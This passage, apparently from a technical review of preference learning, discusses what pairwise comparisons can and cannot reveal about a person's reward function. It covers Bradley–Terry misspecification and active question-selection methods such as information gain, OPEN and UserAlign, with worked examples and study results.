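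Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best possible decisions. In the gamble, a person who judges this way would prefer the clip with the better decision even if it ended in a loss. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify the best policies. They also collected people's choices in a delivery game on a grid, and regret predicted those choices better than summed rewards did. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. It also reduces to the usual model when two clips start from the same state, end the task and involve no chance. The two drafts of an email meet these conditions, so the regret model would not extract more information from the five choices.

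### Order without strength

A system that learns only which response is better for each request can still fail to serve a person well across requests. Suppose developers can release one of two versions of an assistant. Version 1 writes the better condolence letter, and version 2 writes the better invoice email. Two people agree on both comparisons but differ in how much they care about each.

| | Gain from version 1's letter | Gain from version 2's invoice email | Better version |
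|---|---|---|---|
| Cares more about the letter | 10 | 1 | Version 1 |
| Cares more about the invoice | 1 | 10 | Version 2 |

Both people pick the same letter and the same invoice email every time, so any learning method would give them the same version, and one of them would get the wrong one. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no method that learns from choices between responses to the same request can always find the version a person prefers. The proof holds for any number of choices. It assumes that the person has consistent preferences over whole versions of the model, and that developers can't build a version that writes both the better letter and the better invoice email. If they could, knowing how the person ranks the responses to each request would be enough.

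Whitfill and Slocum give some evidence that training does involve such trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model directly on choices. The model's overall fit improved, but its fit got worse on 27% of the comparisons. In another test, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three requests, so they could say which whole model they preferred. A method using the amounts labellers said they would pay for each improvement favoured the right model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method using only their choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the first was right 92% of the time and the second 33%. Choices alone were therefore usually enough in this small test, but strength of preference mattered in about one case in eight.

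*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much worse the result can be. It assumes that a pretrained model has a fixed set of strategies, and that later training changes only which one it uses for each request. The model can't tell some requests apart, so it sometimes has to use the same strategy for requests that call for different ones. A labeller compares every pair of strategies on every request and never makes a mistake.

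For example, suppose the model can't tell two requests apart. A terse answer is worth 1 on the first request and 0 on the second, a thorough answer is worth 0 and 1, and a mixed answer is worth *m* on both. For any *m* between 0 and 1, the labeller ranks the mixed answer second both times. If *m* is 0.9, the mixed answer is the best choice because it is worth 1.8 in total, while each of the others is worth 1. If *m* is 0.1, it is worth only 0.2, and either of the others is worth five times as much.

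Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, some goal exists for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof assumes that there are many more possible requests than strategies or internal representations of requests. This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how much an ordinary person's goals would suffer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem occurs in practice in reasoning, because models that go back and check their work do well overall but look clumsy when the check is unnecessary. In their test, a language model acting as the labeller compared two correct answers to each of 50 questions and usually preferred the one without backtracking.

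Neither proof rules out resolving the ambiguity with a different kind of comparison. In the letter and invoice example, the developers could ask which version the person would rather have, and one reliable answer would settle it. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this type. If people compare lotteries over sequences by their expected reward, their choices determine the reward function up to potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of steps that can't occur. None of these affects the best policy in that environment. But people may need weeks of use to compare two assistants, whereas they can easily compare two emails.

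Developers can also ask people directly how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, stated dollar amounts always lead to the preferred model if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of numerical ratings, which grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

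### When slips reveal strength

The proofs about order seem to conflict with the Bradley–Terry model, which does recover differences in reward. Under that model, people slip more often when two responses are close, so the frequency of slips measures the strength of the preference. If a person picks A over B with probability *p*, the difference in reward is

$$r(A)-r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A draft that wins 73% of the time is better by 1, and one that wins 88% of the time is better by 2, so the win rate shows how much better a draft is. Without errors, the better draft would win every time, whatever the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that noisy comparisons can carry more information than error-free ones.

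The conclusion depends on the noise having exactly this form. Zhao and colleagues consider another model, in which responses have positive utilities *u* and the probability of picking A is *u*(A)/(*u*(A) + *u*(B)). A person choosing between two letters with utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 picks the better one 75% of the time. The same is true of two invoice emails with utilities of 0.03 and 0.01, although the better email is worth only 0.02 more than the other, compared with 0.6 for the letters. Zhao and colleagues prove that training can still go badly wrong under this model, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

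No set of choices could show which of the two models is right, because they make identical predictions. If we set each reward *r* equal to the logarithm of *u*, the second formula becomes the first. A Bradley–Terry fit could therefore predict every choice frequency perfectly and still be wrong about which improvements matter most. To infer how strong a preference is from how often people choose against it, developers have to assume a link between the two, and they can't get that assumption from the choices themselves.

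Measuring the frequencies also takes many repeated comparisons. With *n* repeats of one comparison, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). For a true difference of 2, reducing this to 0.5 takes about 38 repeats, which would use most of a fifty-question budget on one pair of drafts. The person would also remember their earlier answers. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain just one comparison of each pair, so a reward model's frequency estimates must rely on the assumption that similar pairs have similar differences.

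### Wishes and errors

A person's choices depend on what they want and on how well they choose. Someone may pick the short draft because they like short emails, or because they are tired and it is quicker to read. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't separate the two by observing behaviour without further assumptions, even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation.

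"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed behaviour *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any reward function, we can choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces *π*, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does.

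We might hope to reject such explanations because they are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they show that this doesn't help. Three odd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do and chooses perfectly.
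- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always chooses the worst option.

Each of these explanations can be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. A realistic explanation needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways someone's judgement of what chocolate or wine is worth. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it must therefore be longer, though they offer this as a conjecture. They prove that reversing both the wishes and the planner in any realistic explanation gives another explanation of about the same length.

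The mirror image is easy to see in the Bradley–Terry model if we add a number *b* for the person's skill at choosing:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Reversing the signs of both *b* and *r* leaves every probability unchanged. Someone who likes blunt emails and usually picks well makes the same choices as someone who likes polite emails and usually picks badly. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one can cause harm, because the two explanations imply opposite behaviour.

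The standard model assumes that *b* is positive, meaning that people pick what they prefer more often than not. Few would object to that assumption, and it rules out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of remedy and call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so people must share some normative assumptions. They hope that a few minimal ones, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

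Telling a particular kind of error apart from a preference requires an assumption about that error. If the assistant always showed the short draft first, a habit of picking the first draft would explain the five choices just as well as a taste for brevity would. Shuffling the drafts would separate the two explanations, but only because we assume that position has nothing to do with what the person wants from an email. Tiredness is harder to tell apart from a taste for brevity, because a tired person favours short drafts wherever they appear.

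*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a more optimistic result for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. If a doctor who decides well treats patients whenever the probability of disease is above 10%, that doctor must regard a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The paper gives conditions under which such decisions identify exactly how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another, even if they don't decide optimally, and works out how many decisions are necessary. The result depends on this uncertainty, which is absent from choices between two finished emails.

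An assumption about errors can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate problem from ambiguity, because a system with a wrong model of behaviour may infer the wrong reward function with high confidence. They expect no model of human behaviour ever to be entirely accurate, so the important question is how large an error the inference can tolerate. They cite earlier experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

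### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong

When no reward function fits someone's choices, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues define closeness as an average over the pairs in the data, weighted by how often each pair appears. The resulting reward function therefore depends on which pairs developers asked about.

The fitted ranking can depend on which pairs a person is asked about most, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose a person comparing three drafts picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the closest fit gives the drafts equal rewards and predicts 50% for each pair. If A and B are compared eight times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, then C, then B. It predicts that A beats B 75% of the time and that B beats C only 37% of the time,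 when the true figure for both is 80%. Asking the same person mostly about B and C would instead put B first, then A, then C.

More data doesn't correct this kind of error. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues compared choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model with choices they had altered so that no reward function could fit them exactly. The same reward function was the closest fit to both sets.

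| Comparisons | Average error in predicted probability, model correct | Average error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned rewards approached the closest fit in both cases, but with the altered choices the closest fit was itself wrong about the probabilities.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model is appropriate. The model can represent the choices if, for each request, the data could have come from drawing the winning and losing responses independently. Developers sometimes create a winning response by editing the losing one, which breaks this independence and may make the model a poor fit.

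Even a correct model can rank new pairs badly. A fitted reward function orders two responses correctly whenever the error in their estimated reward difference is smaller than the true difference, so pairs that differ very little are the easiest to get wrong. The error depends on connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues' term for how well the compared pairs constrain the differences that matter in later use. They trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on general requests from one of the four datasets. The models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to the test and were right 74% and 75% of the time. A third dataset produced smaller differences in reward but had much higher connectivity, and its model was right 78% of the time. The model trained on the test's own dataset was right 82% of the time.

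### Ranking by average utility when people differ

Methods with a small per-user term start each new user from a shared reward. If people's preferences differ, one choice from each of many people may not even be enough to determine which option has the higher average utility.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1, and 30% prefer B to A by 3. On average, B is better by 0.2. If each person makes one choice according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6% of the time. A population in which everybody prefers A by about 0.1 would produce the same result. A single choice from each person can't distinguish the two populations, however many people take part, because the probability of a choice doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of the preference.

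Asking each person twice does help, because about 70% of people in the mixed population would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in the uniform one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats are necessary in general. It ranks items by average utility across people and tasks and assumes nothing about how one person's utilities relate to another's. Each sampled person compares the same two items on the same task several times.

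A simple method estimates each person's utilities from their own answers and averages the results. This can require a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the average utilities of any two items. The trouble is that estimates from a few answers are biased, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias. Aiyer and Shao avoid it by writing the difference in reward as a series:

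$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

If *p* is the probability that a person picks A, then *p*^*k* is the probability that A wins *k* times in a row. With *d* repeats, a method can estimate the first *d* terms without bias, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. The number of repeats therefore only needs to grow as log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better, because *d* answers from each person determine only the population averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*d*, and two populations can share all of these averages but have opposite rankings.

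The average number of repeats can be even lower. One method picks a random number of repeats for each person, usually small, and gives more weight to the rare long runs. In simulations, it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person and task as the gap, Δ, shrank from 0.06 to 0.002. The number of people and tasks still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ², so halving the gap requires about four times as many. The project as a whole therefore takes a lot of work even though each person does little, and the answers give only a rough idea of what any one person wants.

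Existing data rarely includes repeated answers from the same person to the same comparison. Aiyer and Shao note that a public dataset from January 2024, in which people voted on the responses of competing chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their proofs also assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, and that the relationship between the strength of a preference and how often people choose against it is known and the same for everyone. A person who repeats an answer from memory would appear to have a strong preference, and so would a person with mild preferences who chooses very carefully.

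## Choosing the questions: methods and trials

In the email example, the assistant learned little from five choices because every choice was between a short, blunt draft and a long, polite one. Active query selection means choosing each comparison for what its answer is likely to reveal. When a person will answer only a few questions, it can keep a system from asking ones whose answers it could have predicted, though it can't resolve an ambiguity that would remain after unlimited comparisons.

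### Expected information gain

A common rule is to pick the question whose answer will reduce the system's uncertainty the most on average. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, as it did for a person's slips, and four equally likely reward functions have an entropy, *H(r)*, of two bits. The expected information gain of a question *q* with answer *y* is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(r \mid y, q)\big]$$

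To calculate a pair's expected information gain, the system works out the posterior for each possible answer and averages the entropies of these posteriors, weighted by how likely each answer is. It repeats this for every pair it could show and asks about the one with the largest gain. After the person answers, it updates the posterior and starts again.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use an equivalent form of the same quantity:

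$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(y \mid r, q)\big]$$

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the reward functions they might have. A good question is therefore one the person can answer easily but whose answer the system can't predict.

Suppose there are four equally likely types of user. One question splits them two against two, and another splits them one against three. If users answer without error, the even split always leaves two types, so it yields 1 bit of information. The uneven split leaves one type a quarter of the time, which yields 2 bits, and three types the rest of the time, which yields 0.415 bits. On average, it yields 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits.

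Now suppose people give the wrong answer 20% of the time. Each answer then includes *H*(0.8) = 0.72 bits of noise. Both answers to the even question are still equally likely, so it yields 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. For the uneven question, the answer that fits the lone type comes up 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% of the time, so the answer's entropy is 0.93 bits and the gain is 0.93 − 0.72 = 0.21 bits. In this example, the errors reduce the gain much more than the uneven split does.

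To settle the email example, the assistant could ask the person to choose between a short, gracious draft and a long, blunt one. After the five choices, the probabilities were 0.74 for brevity, 0.25 for bluntness and 0.01 for indifference. At the same 88% reliability as before, a sixth pair of the old kind would provide 0.01 bits of information, while the new pair would provide 0.36 bits, about 40 times as much. If the person chose the long, blunt draft, the odds would move from three to one for brevity to about 2.5 to one for bluntness. The new pair would also have been a better first question, providing 0.31 bits compared with 0.09 for the pair the assistant showed.

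This procedure chooses one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is a fairly small disadvantage when the questions come from a finite list. About 2.3 times as many questions chosen this way provide at least 90% of the information from the best possible sequence. Their stopping rule sets a minimum gain for each question, based on burdens such as the person's time, and ends the questioning when no question is expected to reach its minimum. With a minimum of 0.05 bits per question, the assistant would ask about the new pair but not about another pair of the old kind.

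### Removing the most hypotheses

Another popular rule, called volume removal, picks the question that should eliminate the most hypotheses about the person. For each possible answer, the system multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of that answer under that hypothesis. The drop in the total probability is the volume that the answer removes. The system picks the question whose answers remove the most volume on average.

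If an answer has an overall probability of *P(y)*, the multiplication leaves a total of *P(y)* and removes 1 − *P(y)*. The expected removal is therefore

$$1-\sum_{y} P(y)^2$$

With two possible answers, this is at most one half, and it reaches one half whenever the system considers both answers equally likely. Reaching one half is a sensible goal when answers are perfect, because the question then divides the hypotheses evenly.

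But answers can also be equally likely because the person can't tell the two options apart. In the example with four types and 20% errors, the even question removes 0.5. Two identical drafts also remove 0.5, since everybody would pick between them at random, but their information gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing identical options always maximises volume removal. They argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at another question with a good score.

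The rule can also favour options that differ too little for the person to judge. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal has the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody could reliably give one. Information gain avoids such questions by subtracting the person's own uncertainty.

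*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two rules using simulated users and real people. Each participant answered 30 questions about a robot's behaviour, 15 from each rule, and some of the tasks used a physical robot. Information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. This part of the study included no randomly chosen questions, so it can't show how much better either rule is than asking at random.

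### Asking where the answers have said least

If the system knows which features matter, it can use a simpler rule. Suppose a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which makes this a logistic model. Each pair is described by a vector *z*, the features of one response minus those of the other. After some answers, the system has an estimate of the weights and a matrix that records how much it has learned in each direction:

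$$M = I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,z_s z_s^{\top}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for a prior with a variance of 1 on each weight, and *p_s* is the probability that the person would choose the first response in past question *s*. The uncertainty about the reward difference for a new pair is then approximately

$$\mathrm{variance}(z) = z^{\top} M^{-1} z$$

The system asks about the pair for which this is largest, so it asks along the direction that earlier answers have constrained least.

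In the email example, the two features are shortness and bluntness. All five pairs had *z* = (1, 1), because the favoured draft was both shorter and blunter. At 88% reliability, each answer adds 0.88 × 0.12 × *zz*ᵀ, or about 0.1*zz*ᵀ, to the matrix. The five answers together reduce the variance for another pair of the same kind from 2 to about 1. A short, gracious draft against a long, blunt one has *z* = (1, −1), and its variance is still 2, so this rule picks that question, as information gain does.

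Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that the rule ignores whether the system can already predict which response the person would choose. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The rule selects the first pair because its estimate is less precise, even though its whole range favours the same response. Asking about the second pair would be more useful because its range includes zero. Zhao and Jun's alternative subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and selects the pair with the highest result. Here that is the second pair, which scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the first scores 2 − 3 = −1.

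Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. In their example, one of *d* separate questions has a small true reward difference, *ε*, and the rest have a difference of 1. To get every preferred response right, the old rule needs on the order of *d*/*ε*² labels and theirs needs *d* + 1/*ε*², ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten questions and *ε* = 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 labels versus 110. But even 110 is more than one person would give, and most of those labels go to a near-tie where a mistake would hardly matter to that person.

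Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) combine two of these ideas in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*. Their method looks for pairs whose two answers are about equally likely and that test the direction of greatest remaining uncertainty. It gives extra weight to pairs that people are likely to answer reliably. As in Jamieson and Nowak's eye-test picture, the person is an ideal point in a space of *d* dimensions. Canal and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the average squared error of any method for locating this point. The limit halves only once every *d*/2 questions, which is every two questions in four dimensions and every fifty in a hundred.

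Canal and colleagues tested the method on simulated users choosing among 10,000 foods, with up to 80 questions each. In the main tests, which used four dimensions, selected pairs located the simulated user's ideal point more accurately than random pairs did, even when the user's mistakes did not follow the pattern the method assumed. Random pairs did better than two earlier selection methods, including Jamieson and Nowak's. Those methods did not model slips when choosing pairs, whereas the random condition used a full Bayesian posterior to interpret the answers. In this test, good interpretation of answers to random pairs therefore improved accuracy more than selecting pairs without such interpretation. The map of foods came from 958,479 similarity judgements by other people, which Canal and colleagues did not count as part of the effort of learning about a user.

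### When a language model supplies the features and the wording

All these methods require a list of the features of a response that might matter, and pairs of responses that differ in the right ways. Researchers once had to work these out by hand for news articles or emails. A language model can now list the features and write the questions.

An early example is OPEN, which Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. They used it to learn which news articles a person would want to read, with GPT-4 as the language model. It works as follows:

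1. GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The system sets a prior over the person's weights, allowing more variation in the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers questions in which each option has two of the ten features. There are 45 possible options and so 990 pairs, and it picks the pair with the largest expected information gain.
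4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a readable question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The system updates its beliefs about the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the next question.

To predict a choice between two real articles, the system has GPT-4 score each article on the ten features, then applies the learned weights. The person's answers can only affect the weights, so if the person mainly cares about something that isn't on GPT-4's list, such as whether an article is funny, no choice of questions will reveal it.

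Handa and colleagues tested OPEN against other ways of asking and predicting, with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 test pairs. The researchers measured how much the system's accuracy improved over those five minutes, giving more credit for early gains.

OPEN did best. With the same features and prediction method, its questions led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 chose on its own. The learned weights also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did after reading the conversation, when both used the same questions. People did much worse when they saw only the raw lists of features, which suggests that the wording mattered as well as the choice of question. Participants' own rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly. The study did not test random questions,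 so OPEN's questions may have done well partly because GPT-4's were unusually repetitive or uninformative.

A system can also describe a new user by their resemblance to other people instead of by a list of features. The method in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* starts with screen designs that earlier users have compared. It treats a new user as if they were one of those earlier users and keeps a probability for each. It then picks the screen pairs with the largest expected information gain about which earlier user the newcomer resembles. To predict a new choice, it finds similar pairs in the earlier data and gives more weight to the answers of users who seem most like the newcomer. With 16 earlier users, identifying the closest would take at most four bits. Relying on earlier users keeps this number small, but it leaves the system with no good way to describe someone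 whose tastes are unlike all of theirs.

The language model can also write the hypotheses. In APRICOT (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a robot learns where a person likes to keep food in a refrigerator. After two demonstrations, a language model writes several possible preferences consistent with what the person did, and a plan for each. If one plan would work well enough under all the likely preferences, the robot asks nothing. Otherwise, the model writes yes-or-no questions and estimates how a person with each preference would answer them. The system then asks the question with the largest expected gain.

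In 100 test cases with a language model simulating the user, the system asked an average of 2.15 questions and found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time. It did better on both measures than methods that used a language model to choose what to ask and when to stop. At one bit per answer, 2.15 answers can distinguish only about four alternatives. The method works with so few because the demonstrations and the language model have already narrowed the possibilities to a short list. It assumes that the right preference is on that list.

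### Searching a fixed pool of responses

A system may not need to learn a person's general tastes to answer one request. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which searches a fixed set of responses for the one a person likes best. For a question such as what to cook for dinner, GPT-4o writes 20 responses. Half are ordinary samples, and the other half come from asking the model to think of different interests a person might have and write a response for each. For image requests, an image model produces 40 pictures.

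A pretrained network converts each text into 64 numbers, or each image into 512, and UserAlign assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. At each step, the person compares the response that scores highest under the current estimate of the weights with the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that still seem possible. UserAlign can stop once no response could beat the current best by more than a small margin.

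UserAlign treats every answer as free of error, so each choice rules out all the weights that would have predicted the opposite one. A single mistake can therefore exclude the person's true weights. If the answers contradict each other, UserAlign uses the weights that fit them best. Pădurean and colleagues also have a version that allows for mistakes and provably finds a nearly optimal response, but it needed more questions in their simulations.

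The researchers tested UserAlign on 960 people recruited online. Half chose according to their own tastes, and half played an assigned character. In each half, some saw pairs that UserAlign had selected and others saw random pairs. Each person then compared the model's default response with the chosen response to the same request, and with a response drawn at random from the pool. The table gives the percentage who preferred each response to the default.

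| Task | Comparisons | Random response | Chosen after random pairs | Chosen by UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Food, assigned character | 5 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food, assigned character | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
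| Images, assigned character | 10 | 46.9% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images, assigned character | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all. For people choosing food by their own taste, five random pairs raised the win rate by 29.5 points over a random response, and selecting the pairs added another 5.9. UserAlign was ahead in every row, but each figure for the two question methods comes from 120 people and has a standard error of about three to four points. For people's own tastes, none of the four differences between selected and random pairs reaches two standard errors. The advantage was larger when people played assigned characters, perhaps because people playing a simple character answer more consistently.

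The win rates also don't show how much of the result came from personalization. Almost everyone may prefer some of the 20 responses to the default, and UserAlign would tend to find those too. An other-user control, in which people judged the response chosen for somebody else, would have separated the two effects, but there wasn't one. The study also didn't test whether what the system had learned about a person would help with a different request.

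Identifying one response takes little information, at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits for 20 responses and 5.3 bits for 40. If nothing is known about how the responses are related, finding a favourite among 20 takes 19 comparisons, since each eliminates at most one response. UserAlign can use fewer because the pretrained network indicates which responses are similar, so a choice between two of them is also evidence about the others. The model had already written all 20 responses, and the person's choices only determined which one they got.

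### Selected and random comparisons in training

Developers have also tried active selection to reduce the number of labels needed to train a model. Here the results are mixed, and random selection sometimes does better.

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on a public dataset of people's judgements about which responses are more helpful or harmless. They used a small language model, Gemma 2, to turn each response into a fixed list of numbers and trained only the weights on those numbers. The system chose 50 pairs at a time and updated the weights after each batch. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule led to better predictions of held-out choices than random selection and four other methods did. A rule of the least-constrained kind did well early but later improved more slowly. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new requests. Two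 larger reward models scored their method's picks higher on average, though some differences were within the margin of error.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing questions rather than picking them at random when tuning whole language models. The study applied the direct training rule of Rafailov and colleagues to four models with up to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B). As training went on, each model wrote several responses to every request, and an automated judge labelled some of the pairs. The judges were three open reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. Each training set had 10,000 examples and covered harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following.

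The active selection method first picked the requests for which the model's responses were most unpredictable. Among those, it picked the pairs of responses with the largest difference in reward according to the model itself. Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before this training. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and active selection in the other 10, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5 as the judge, for example, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, with each round of selection and training lasting 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection.

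Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with two of the weaker judges. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and in one example the model ended up producing only empty responses while its win rate kept rising. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 and 12.4 points with random pairs under the two judges, but hardly changed with selected pairs. Selection didn't reliably prevent such losses, though. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions with one of the same judges, it lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Each of these averages comes from only three runs.

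In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of selection can help a great deal. They collected responses to each request from 30 language models. A reward model predicted the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the system then chose two responses for a large language model to judge. The study's two new rules select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One picks the pair with the largest plausible difference. The other draws a random set of plausible scores and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

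Models tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models tuned on 60,000 random pairs. With the full set of about 60,000 requests, the new rules raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.0 and 12.7 points, and random pairs raised it by 4.6. Three older selection rules, designed to find uncertain pairs or the best response, raised it by 1.6 to 2.3 points. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two of the older rules often chose two strong responses, so the model learned little from the difference between them.

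The same study shows that these gains need not come from learning more about the judge's preferences, since training on clear contrasts can also improve a model's responses. One method used no judgements. It always paired a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family, and treated the larger model's response as the winner. This raised the average score by 13.7 points, more than either new rule. However, a reward model trained on those pairs improved by only 10 points on a separate test of predicting preferences, compared with 27.8 points for one trained on random pairs.

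### One person's answers and thousands of labels

These trials study two different problems, so they only seem to disagree about whether selection works. In one, a system has to learn a few numbers about one person from five to fifty answers, using features it already knows. In the other, developers use thousands of labels to adjust a model for everyone.

Selecting the questions could matter more when there are few answers. Suppose a person's ideal email is between 0 and 1,000 words long, with every length equally likely, and they always pick the draft closer to that length. Each selected question can halve the remaining range. If the midpoint between the two drafts' lengths is instead random, *k* questions leave an average of 2/(*k* + 2) of the original range.

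| Questions | Range left by selected pairs | Average range left by random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 words | 286 words |
| 10 | 1 word | 167 words |
| 20 | far less than a word | 91 words |
| 10,000 | far less than a word | 0.2 words |

With only five questions, selecting them gives a useful estimate instead of a vague one, but after 10,000 both methods have found the length more precisely than anyone needs. Jamieson and Nowak's result that selected questions can rank *n* items with on the order of *d* log *n* comparisons reflects the same contrast. Selection would help less with real people answering, because the later selected questions compare drafts that differ by only a few words, and people would often answer those wrongly.

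Tuning a whole model is also less like searching for one unknown number. The model's weights are not a short list of known features, and researchers usually judge the result by the quality of the responses, not by how accurately they estimated a reward function. Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting comparisons adds little after pretraining, because a model with a strong prior needs only small adjustments and its own random responses already vary enough.

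This may also explain why choosing pairs with large differences helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. Melikidze's team could pair responses from 30 models of very different quality, whereas Oh's team had only responses from the model it was training, which tend to be more alike. The two studies also used different methods to estimate the differences, so the pool of responses may not be the whole explanation.

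Only UserAlign's study compared selected questions with random ones for real people who each gave five to twenty answers. Canal and colleagues made the same comparison with simulated users. Handa and colleagues studied real people giving a few answers, but compared OPEN only with other ways of choosing or presenting questions, and the robot studies compared one selection rule with another. Zhao and Jun's test on human judgements used fixed features, as a system for one person might, but it took its labels from a general dataset and chose them 50 at a time. With batches that large, a person would answer fifty questions before the system used any of their answers to choose the next one.

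## How a pretrained model makes a few answers go further

A few answers, even to well-chosen questions, give a system at most a few dozen bits of information about a person, and usually much less. Whether that is enough depends on the probabilities the system started with.

### Prior odds and ten answers

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds. For two hypotheses about a person's reward function, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the person's choices *D*,

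$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid D)}{P(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid r_1)}{P(D \mid r_2)}$$

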